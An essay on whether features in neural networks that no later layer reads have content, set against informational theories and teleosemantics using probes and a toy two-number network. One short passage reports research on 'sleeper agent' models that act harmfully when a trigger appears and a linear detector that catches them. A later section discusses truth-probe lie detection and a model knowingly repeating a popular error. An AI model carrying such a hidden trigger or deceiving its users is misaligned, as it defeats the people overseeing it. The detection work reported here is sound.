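# Whether features in neural networks have content when nothing reads them

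## What an unread feature is, and why its content is in doubt

A neural network turns an input, such as the first half of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers produced between input and output are its activations. Nobody chooses them by hand. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine the activations each input produces. To learn how the activations relate to the input, researchers train a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. Probes have recovered the grammatical number of a subject, the state of an Othello board and, less reliably, the truth of a statement. When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the network "represents" the property.

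A successful probe shows that the property leaves a trace in the activations, but not that the trace affects anything. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. An unread feature is a leftover of this kind, which a probe can find but no later process in the network depends on. It is unclear whether such a feature means anything. A direction in the activations whose value rises for news and falls for fiction might be about genre, or it might merely vary with genre, as the depth of a puddle varies with last night's rain without being about it.

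### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries a meaning, in this case a pattern of activations or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it represents as being the case. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a neuron or a direction inside the model and sometimes a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Anyone with access to the network can measure the vehicle of an unread feature, so only its content is in doubt.

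A feature here is a direction or pattern in the activations that varies with some property of the input, which makes it a vehicle or a candidate for one. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must also be causally relevant to the expression of its associated concept. Their definition suits people who want to control models, but it rules out unread features by definition, and we would still need a name for the directions that probes find.

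Anything with content has a standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which is true on sunny days and false on others; a state that could not be false on a dull day would not be that belief. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the case at hand, and many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent anything. A correlation alone has no such standard. If a direction that is usually high for news is also high for a short story, the correlation is imperfect, but the high value is a mistake only if some further fact makes it one.

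The same encyclopedia entry says a theory of content has two tasks, to explain why a state has any content at all and to explain why it has that content rather than some other. Both are harder for unread features. Even if the direction does have content, a theory must still explain why that content is genre. News articles also differ from fiction in sentence length, tense and the number of proper names, and the direction will vary with all of these. Later use can't determine which of them an unread feature represents, because there is no later use.

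### Upstream, downstream and the channel between

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network in two at the point under study. The upstream part turns an input into an activation, which is a list of numbers, and the downstream part turns the activation into the output. A reader, which philosophers call a consumer, is any downstream process whose behaviour depends on the feature. Whether a feature is read therefore depends on where the network is divided. For example, layer 6 may depend on a direction that is still present in the activations at layer 20, even though nothing after layer 20 depends on it.

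Transformers, the design behind today's language models, make this easy to picture. For each word or piece of a word they keep one running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms the numbers at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. A component reads by taking a linear projection of the stream (weighted sums of its numbers) and writes by adding its result back in. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single attention head works with a small part of them, often 64 or 128, so different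 components can use different subspaces without interfering. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, traced low-rank subspaces that earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information a component adds to the residual stream persists unless another component deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information, perhaps only on some inputs, by reading a direction and writing its negative. But reading and writing use separate weights, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that everything a layer writes will be read.

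### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and predicts one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Researchers fit the weights to a set of labelled examples and test them on new ones. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "plural direction". A more complex probe can find things that a linear one misses, so whether a property is decodable depends on the kind of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires.

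A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by comparing a standard task, tagging each word with one of 45 parts of speech, with a control task in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but one memorised far more of the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5.

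*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations contribute nothing when the labels are random, after its own probe reached 74.48 percent on one such task. Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a model's states as it writes out its reasoning. A probe might score well there just by detecting how far along the chain a state comes from, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control.

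These precautions all concern the relation between the probe and the activations. Every figure would be the same if the downstream part of the network were missing.

### A network with two numbers

A toy network makes the gap plain. It reads a passage that breaks off before a verb ("The keys to the cabinet ...") and chooses between a singular verb and a plural one. At the cut, its hidden state is just two numbers:

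h = (p, t)

Here p is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and t is +1 if the passage comes from a news article and −1 if it comes from fiction. The downstream part computes a score for the plural verb:

y = 2p + 0·t

A positive score y favours "are" and a negative one favours "is". In either genre, y is 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. If y is the log-odds of a plural verb, the network gives that verb a probability of about 88 percent when the subject is plural and about 12 percent when it is singular.

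A linear probe for genre needs only the weights (0, 1), and it finds t every time. It also passes the control. When each of a few thousand nouns gets one of two labels at random, a linear probe for those labels does little better than chance, because h doesn't distinguish one plural noun in a news article from another. Selectivity is therefore near 50 points, about as high as a task with two labels allows. A probe for number, with weights (1, 0), does exactly as well. So p and t do equally well by every standard from the probing literature described so far.

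They differ in their effects downstream. Setting p to 0 makes the score 0, so the network has no preference between the two verbs, while setting t to 0 changes no output on any input. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a direction "causally inert" when swapping its value between inputs leaves the output nearly unchanged. In a real network, the direction runs across thousands of numbers and the downstream part is far from linear, so nobody can find the zero by inspection, as one can here.

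### Five cases

An ablation that changes nothing, or nothing that anybody measured, is compatible with several quite different situations.

In the simplest case of an unread feature, nothing has ever read t. The weight on t was 0 when training began and stayed at 0 throughout, while the upstream part of the network kept writing t into the hidden state.

Suppose instead that halfway through training the score was y = 2p + 0.5t, because plural verbs happened to be more common in the news articles, and that an engineer or a later round of training then reduced the 0.5 to 0, so that nothing reads t any more. The finished network may match the never-read one weight for weight and differ only in its past. Anyone who says that t has content in only one of these networks has to hold that content depends on history.

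A network can also read a feature on only some inputs. Let the score be y = 2p + g·t, where g is 1 when the subject is a collective noun such as "team" and 0 otherwise. (British sports pages write "the team are".) For "the keys", g is 0 and removing t does nothing. For "the team", with p = −1, the score is −1 in news and −3 in fiction, and removing t changes both to −2. An experimenter who tested only nouns such as "key" and "cabinet" would wrongly conclude that the network never reads t.

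A probe's label can also be wrong for a feature that something reads. Suppose the news sentences in the training text are long and the fictional ones short, and the network has a second output, z = −t, a score for ending the sentence at the next word. Removing t changes z but not the verb. Something reads t, but z behaves as if t represented sentence length, and the label "genre" comes from the person who sorted the probe's examples. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes on negations of the statements the probes had learned from. The probes did worse than chance, as if they had picked up some surface correlate of truth in simple positive sentences. Even a probe that works can have this kind of mismatch. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe into finer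 features. The features the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12 percent with those that most affected the model's answer.

In the last case the only reader is outside the network. The score is y = 2p + 0·t as before, but an engineer has attached the genre probe and uses its output to sort passages into two folders. Barez and colleagues describe a serious use of this arrangement. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) worked with "sleeper agents", models that behave harmfully only when a trigger appears in the input. They built a linear detector from a few contrasting prompts that included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Its AUROC was above 99 percent, where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect separation. The detector works whether or not the model uses the direction it reads.

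### What hangs on the answer

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation, and in that sense t is part of a representation by definition. Harding argues that many explanations of model behaviour need a stronger sense. In her example, BERT, an older language model, wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that some state in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented "waltzes". It also implies that the verdict would have changed if that state had been correct.

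For the two-number network, the same pattern gives "It chose the plural verb because it took the passage for news", which is false because a plural subject gives a score of 2 in both genres. On any theory of content, a feature with no effect on an output cannot explain that output. Whether t still means *news* is a further question. To conclude that a feature means nothing because it explains nothing, one needs the premise that a state has content only if something uses it, once used it, or could use it. Each version of this premise sorts the five cases differently. Millière and Buckner, who allow that encoded information may be "merely epiphenomenal", report that naturalistic theories have largely converged on requiring use of some kind.

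In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, some 37 times chance. The paper describes this as "present but not used". One could say that the model knew the answer and failed to give it, or make the much weaker claim that an outsider with labelled examples could work the answer out from the activations.

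The choice matters most for lie detection, because a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes for truth in 2023, called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann replied that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in ways that fit the belief's content. If they are right and the truth direction is unread, the probe has detected a mismatch between the output and a correlate of truth. An engineer may still find that warning useful, but it would not yet be grounds for saying that the model lied.

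## Content as information that could be recovered

The most direct argument that unread features have content is that content doesn't depend on being read. On an informational theory, a state's content is the information it carries, and it carries information by depending on its source in the right way. The genre direction t in the two-number network depends on the passage's genre, so on this theory it would keep its content even if someone deleted the downstream part of the network.

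### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the theory its best-known form in a book of 1981. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, repeats the book's central definition. A signal r carries the information that a source s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes the probability of petrol 1. The dependence must also be lawful. If two phones ring at the same moments by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other caller.

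The definition doesn't require anything to use the information. Dretske holds that information exists "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it". In the two-number network, the probability that the passage is news is 1 when t = +1, so t carries that information, just as p carries the information that the subject is plural.

Dretske thought that a structure becomes a belief only if, beyond carrying information, it acquires through learning the function of carrying a certain kind of information. He later tied that function to the control of behaviour. A purely informational theory of content requires only that a structure carry information, so it is the version that most supports the claim that unread features have content.

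Dretske argues that the probability must be exactly 1 because with a lower threshold, say 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G (each with probability 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on. Suppes objected to this requirement in *Probability and information*, and Scarantino (2015) argues in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that hardly any real signal meets it. A ringing doorbell, for example, doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door, because children sometimes ring and run away. Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about a state of affairs by changing its probability relative to some background data, which is much closer to what a probe measures.

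### From a probe's loss to bits

The standard measure of how much one thing tells us about another is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, such as genre, and h is the network's state. H(Z) is the average uncertainty about Z without knowing h, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no property when both answers are equally common. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows h. Calculating H(Z | h) directly would require the true probabilities, which are unknown, but a probe can be used to estimate it.

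For each example, the probe assigns a probability q to the correct label, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

loss = H(Z | h) + the probe's average estimation error

The estimation error is a KL divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as H(Z | h), and so

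I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Take a balanced yes-or-no property and a probe that is always 95 percent confident and is right 95 percent of the time. Its loss is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

so the state carries at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits about the property. A probe with the same accuracy but 99.9 percent confidence would have a loss of about 0.50 bits, because the loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. The bound would drop to 0.50 bits, although the state would be the same.

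Scarantino measures the information a single signal carries about a condition as the logarithm of the condition's probability given the signal divided by its probability without the signal. If the 95 percent matches the true probabilities, a state that points to news carries log₂(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.93 bits when the passage is news and log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ −3.32 bits when it is fiction. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these values again average 0.71 bits. Dretske warns that such averages measure how much information there is but don't identify what the information is. The messages that his grandmother had a stroke and that his daughter is getting married have an average amount of information, but no average content. Likewise, the 0.71 bits are about genre only because somebody labelled the examples by genre.

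### Why plain information is too generous

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Control tasks are motivated by the worry that a probe may have learned the task by itself, which they reject as "a false dichotomy". On their view, the probe that memorised Hewitt and Liang's random tags had found information that was in ELMo's activations, because each tag depended on the word and the activations identify the word.

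The trouble is that by this standard the activations contain far too much. According to the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information:

I(Z; f(x)) ≤ I(Z; x)

A state f(x) computed from an input x can't contain more information about Z than x does. If no two inputs produce the same state, the state contains just as much, because one could in principle recover the input from it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, and that we would learn about language rather than about BERT from a perfect probe.

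They tried the measure on parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT's activations reduced it more than fastText's vectors in only five of the languages. In theory they can't reduce it less, since they identify the word as well as its context, so the shortfall in the other six must come from the probes.

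Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the usual kind of language model, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. With probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts produce different states at the last position, and training by gradient descent preserves this. They also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no pair that produced the same state.

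They also recovered prompts in practice. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It reconstructed 20-token prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the states at every position in a layer. The last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the remaining difficulty entirely to computation, since the answer is unique.

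This is a problem for the view that carrying information is enough for having content. A language model's state carries full information about whether the prompt has an even number of letters, and about every other property that the text determines. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. In exact arithmetic, even the state's position along almost any single direction carries all this information, because distinct states share a position only along exceptional directions. If carrying information were enough for content, the genre probe would not have shown anything special about t.

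### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare the situation to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f turns a state into probabilities for the labels, and V must also allow a decoder to ignore the state and guess from overall frequencies. The definitions are

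H_V(Z | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[h](Z) that any f in V can reach

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest average without access to h. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, and the 95 percent probe is the best of them, the state has 0.71 bits of usable information. This is now the quantity itself and no longer a lower bound on something larger.

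On this measure, processing can create information. Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the passage is news exactly when they are equal. The two numbers determine the genre, so the hidden state has 1 bit of plain information about it. But no linear probe can get its loss below 1 bit, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can read the genre from it perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms: a highly non-linear encoding has a lot of information in total but little that a downstream model can use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of data a probe can learn from, and processing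 can add information under that limit too.

Usable information gives much more sensible results for t. A linear probe gets a full bit about genre from t, and presumably almost nothing about whether the number of letters is even. But the amount of information now depends on V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative", and an unread feature has no observer inside the network.

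### Recovering inputs from damaged features

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines representation by what a readout can recover from a feature. Part of a brain or network turns inputs into features, and a readout π is any procedure that turns features into signals such as "snake" or "news". A feature h represents a signal s if and only if π(h) = s. The cause of h doesn't matter, so h can represent s even if no input would ever produce h.

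To define error, they need a second mapping, which gives the true signal for each input. A feature misrepresents when the readout's output differs from the true signal. They set one condition, called representation capability, which requires the readout to be right about at least two inputs whose true signals differ. In their example, someone looks at a rope and reports a snake. If the report is the readout, the activity in the person's visual cortex represents a snake and misrepresents the rope.

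Their experiments measure how far one can move a network's features and still recover the input from them. They took 64 photographs, computed the features at each convolutional layer of VGG19, an image classifier, and added random noise. Then they searched for an image whose features matched the noisy ones as closely as possible. They measured distance as one minus the correlation, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no correlation. In the lower layers, they could move the features a distance of 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original.

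The largest move that still allowed recovery to this standard averaged 0.81 at the first convolutional layer, 0.73 at the start of the third block of layers and 0.11 at the start of the fifth. Some of this robustness comes from the search, which used an image generator that tends to remove noise. When the generator worked on noisy pixels without the network, the figure was 0.32. The generator alone therefore can't explain the robustness of the early layers, but the fifth block was less robust than raw pixels.

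For text, recovery counted as successful if no more than 30 percent of the tokens were wrong. Recovery was nearly perfect in the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m after moves of up to 0.7, and weaker in GPT-2, though still well above chance for most moves. In one example from BERT's lowest layer, the recovered text had almost no errors after a move of 0.4, but 57 percent of its tokens were wrong after a move of 0.8.

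The search runs each candidate through only the upstream part of the network. The experiments are good evidence that features hold their information redundantly, but like a probe's accuracy, they provide no evidence about whether the network reads that information.

### Too many contents

Dretske accepts that a signal has many informational contents. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives an example from the visual cortex. Some cells there respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If representing is just carrying information, these cells represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture at once.

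Requiring a lawful dependence shortens the list. If all the spheres in some place just happen to be plastic, a state that depends on shape carries the information that a thing is spherical but not that it is plastic. To apply the same test to t, suppose again that the news sentences in the training text are long and the fictional ones short. An experimenter could give the network long sentences from fiction and short ones from the news. If t followed the length, it would carry information about length, and its link with genre would be an accident of the training text. Nothing has to read t for this test to apply, because the test concerns only the part of the network upstream of t.

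But it can't reduce the list to one item. By what Dretske calls the xerox principle, if a signal carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then the signal also carries the information that C. The term k in his definition, which stands for what the receiver already knows, adds more items. If a receiver knows that every long sentence in a collection comes from the news, then for that receiver a high t carries the information that the sentence is news.

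### No room for mistakes

Dretske holds that information can't be false. If t is high for all news and also for one kind of short story, then a high t doesn't carry the information that the passage is news. At most it carries the information that the passage is news or a story of that kind, which is true every time t is high. This is known as the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a cow at night that sets off a network's activations for "horse". If we use mutual information to decide what those activations mean, they mean "horse, or cow at night", and the network hasn't made a mistake.

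Moving from certainty to probability doesn't help explain misrepresentation. If a high t makes news 95 percent probable and the passage turns out to be fiction, the signal was misleading, but news was still 95 percent probable given the signal. Baker and colleagues describe people wearing prism glasses, who at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system has as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a lack of information can't explain the error. Harding therefore treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a separate criterion, alongside information and use.

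Usable information comes a little closer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version for single cases that is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. The misleading piece of fiction would score −3.32 bits, as before. But that score is for a decoder that predicts genre, and one that predicts length might do very well on the same state.

Fixing a readout makes error possible, but whether a state is in error depends on which readout is chosen. A long sentence from a story might have t = +1. The state misrepresents the sentence if the readout turns a positive t into "news", but is correct if the readout turns it into "long". The condition that Onoo and colleagues set is very weak. Both readouts satisfy it, and so would one that was right about only one news article and one story, which would make nearly every state a misrepresentation.

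### Who fixes the readout

In the rope example, the readout is the person's own, but Onoo and colleagues also allow readouts from outside. They count a sleeping brain as representing a dog if a decoder trained on the person's waking brain activity outputs "dog" when scientists apply it during sleep. The scientists can check this result by waking the sleeper and asking. They can't do a similar check for an unread feature, because the network has no readout of its own to compare with the decoder's output.

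Perhaps the architecture can determine the readout. Transformer components read linearly, so a linear decoder can use roughly the same information as a later component could, regardless of the researcher's interests. Neuroscientists often justify linear decoders similarly, as stand-ins for the next brain area. Baker and colleagues warn that the assumption may be too strict, because single neurons can perform non-linear operations, or too lax, because real connections are sparse. Even where the assumption is right, it settles only what information is available. The readouts for "news" and "long" put the same weights on the same direction and differ only in how someone has labeled their outputs.

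That leaves the researcher, who chooses the labels. Baker and colleagues say that whether a format is usable always depends on assumptions about the decoder, much as an encrypted file represents its original contents only for people with the key. They add that nothing at this level settles disagreements about which tasks and decoders are right. The content then belongs to the feature and readout together. Onoo and colleagues' definition makes this explicit, since "h represents s" is neither true nor false until someone supplies π.

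A defender could reply that relative facts are still facts. Sugar is soluble in water even if nobody ever dissolves it, and likewise a linear probe could recover genre from t even if nobody ever fits one. This reply is a good defense of the claim that the information is available, but a weaker defense of the claim that the state has content, because content needs a standard of correctness. If the state is wrong under one possible readout and right under another, and the network contains neither readout, then the state by itself is neither right nor wrong.

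One commenter on the dialogue about horses and cows suggests judging activations by the predictions they produce, so that a "horse" activation is mistaken if it makes the observer expect a horse and the flashlight then shows a cow. This seems right for features that feed into predictions, but an unread feature doesn't contribute to any.

### Verdicts on the five cases

If content is just lawfully carried information, t has content in all five cases, and that content depends only on the part of the network upstream of t. The direction that nothing has ever read carries one bit about genre when the two genres are equally common. So does the direction that nothing reads any more, since a network's past makes no difference to the information a direction carries now. Where the network reads t only for collective nouns, t carries the same information for "the keys" as for "the team".

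On an informational theory, the second output, z, is irrelevant to the case of the wrong label. Whether the label is correct depends on what t follows when genre and length are no longer correlated. If t followed genre, "genre" would be a correct label, even though the only reader uses t as a measure of length.

Attaching an outside probe adds no information to t, but it makes error possible because something now reads t. When the probe sends a story to the news folder, the state has misrepresented the story, but only because the engineer labeled the folder "news".

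## Content fixed by what the reader was selected to do

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content by purposes within the system. Evolution or learning supplies these purposes, as the engineer did for the genre probe. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau were the first to build such a theory around the reader. On their view, a state means whatever must be true for its reader's response to succeed, where past successes of that kind explain why the reader exists.

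### Alarm calls

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses vervet monkeys' alarm calls as his example. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, to which they respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down, respectively. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers, or readers. Papineau holds that the consumers' behaviour determines what a call means. Looking up is the right response to an eagle, so the call that makes monkeys look up means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes often set it off.

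He puts this in a general form. A consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve some end E. The content of R is C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is avoiding capture and C is the presence of an eagle. A call set off by a cloud is false because no eagle is present.

Most calls could be false. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of fitness by looking up needlessly and 1,000 by failing to look up when there is an eagle. Looking up is then better on average whenever the chance of an eagle is above roughly 1 in 1,000, so evolution could easily favour a call that is wrong 99 times in 100. On Papineau's account, such a call still means "eagle", even though someone who heard it should think an eagle unlikely. He compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although nearly all of them die without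 doing so.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and its motor control. The consumer's job may simply be to produce another representation. Papineau's example is an edge detector in the visual system whose output goes to a mechanism that represents whole objects. The output represents edges because that mechanism treats it in ways appropriate to edges.

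### Functions that come from history

All this relies on purposes, or functions, which also need explaining. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains them historically. Roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped, which helped spread the genes for hearts. An item can also get a function from the device that made it, if that device normally does its own job by making such items.

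In Millikan's theory of content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has shaped to cooperate. It belongs to a set of possible signals, and a rule maps each signal to a condition. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash maps to danger at the same place and time, because that mapping must hold for diving to protect beavers in what Millikan calls the Normal way.

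"Normal" here refers to how earlier consumers did their job on the occasions that helped to preserve them, not to what is average. Millikan points out that if we threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and under those conditions the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode.

### Training as selection

Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all allow learning to create functions, so a neural network doesn't need to be bred from a population of ancestors to have them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training a language model is selection through learning, which stabilises the roles of its internal states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) endorses the argument. On this view, the later layers are the consumers. Training gave them their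 current weights because earlier versions of those layers, responding to the same features, reduced the model's errors.

In the two-number network, p is +1 for a plural subject and the score is y = 2p. Papineau's scheme applies as follows:

R: p = +1

B: raising the log-odds of a plural verb by 2

E: giving a high probability to the verb that the passage really has

C: the subject is plural

When p = +1, the network's loss is 0.18 bits if the next verb is plural and 3.07 bits if it is singular. The response to p = +1 reduced the loss only when the subject was plural, and those cases explain why training gave p a positive weight. If "cabinet" causes the upstream part of the network to set p to −1 for "The keys to the cabinet", the state is false because the subject, "keys", is plural.

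The response also works only if the passage is in English, but p doesn't mean "this is English". According to several interpreters of Millikan, a state's content includes only conditions specific to that state, and the passage is also in English when p = −1.

On this theory, a feature needs more than a reader to have content. Suppose a later component computes s = 3t from the genre direction t, and nothing depends on s. The component reads t, but its response never helped to reduce the loss, so there is no end E and therefore no condition C.

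### What language models' features could be about

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies the theory to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Mallory argues that their descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding for "dog" is about the contexts of the word "dog" rather than about dogs. As with the beavers' splashes, changes in an embedding correspond to changes in its content. On this account, embeddings are also "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

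An abstract for a talk on the same project, Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, identifies the case as Word2Vec, a method from 2013. In its best-known form, Word2Vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. It multiplies word vectors by neighbour vectors to predict which words occur near each other. The neighbour vectors are a natural candidate for the consumer, but people usually discard them after training and keep the word vectors.

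Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world outside the text. On their account, a state must carry information about the thing it represents and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Models easily meet the first condition, because they learn from text written by people who interact with the world. The second is harder to meet, because the immediate task in pre-training is only to predict the next token.

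Their main argument concerns the later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. If people prefer the more accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model produce them. Because accuracy depends on how the world is, these states therefore acquire the function of tracking facts, although the model may still make many mistakes.

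They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. The same situation can be described in many different sentences, so tracking the situation is often more efficient than memorising the sentences. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in it for whether a square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a tile from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. These directions have readers, and training produced the directions because they help to predict legal moves.

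Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has meaning when it isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate matters, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning supplies the kind of function that meaning requires.

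*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) denies that LLMs' features represent the world. It argues that the features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotators' judgements. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that the models' selection history gets its connection with the world from human raters.

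Papineau's scheme shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the raters all believe the myth that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. They prefer answers that repeat it, and training strengthens whatever internal state led to those answers. If the end E is the raters' approval, the condition for success is that the raters believe the statement, and its truth matters only insofar as it affects their beliefs. A frog's case is different because a fly nourishes it regardless of what anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people also learn about uranium from others and can still think about it. That is a good answer to the worry that a model's information is second-hand, but it doesn't establish which condition the training rewarded.

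In this dispute, a "truth direction" could mean either "this is true" or "people would accept this". A lie detector built on a direction with the second meaning would miss a model that knowingly repeats a popular error. But both sides assign content by asking what selection favoured a state for, so neither gives any content to a direction that selection never favoured for anything.

### Never read, and no longer read

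If nothing has ever read t, there is no response B, and so no condition under which B succeeds. On Millikan's and Papineau's theory, t therefore has no content, even though the probe is perfectly accurate. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sums up teleosemantics as requiring both the right history of selection and the right downstream use, and this t has had no downstream use. One could still look for a function in the upstream part that writes t, as producer-based theories do.

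In the network whose score was y = 2p + 0.5t halfway through training, somebody then removed t's reader by setting the 0.5 to 0. Before that, t had content because the reader's response to it helped to predict verbs, which helps explain why training gave t a weight of 0.5. If functions depend on history, removing the reader afterwards doesn't change what t was for.

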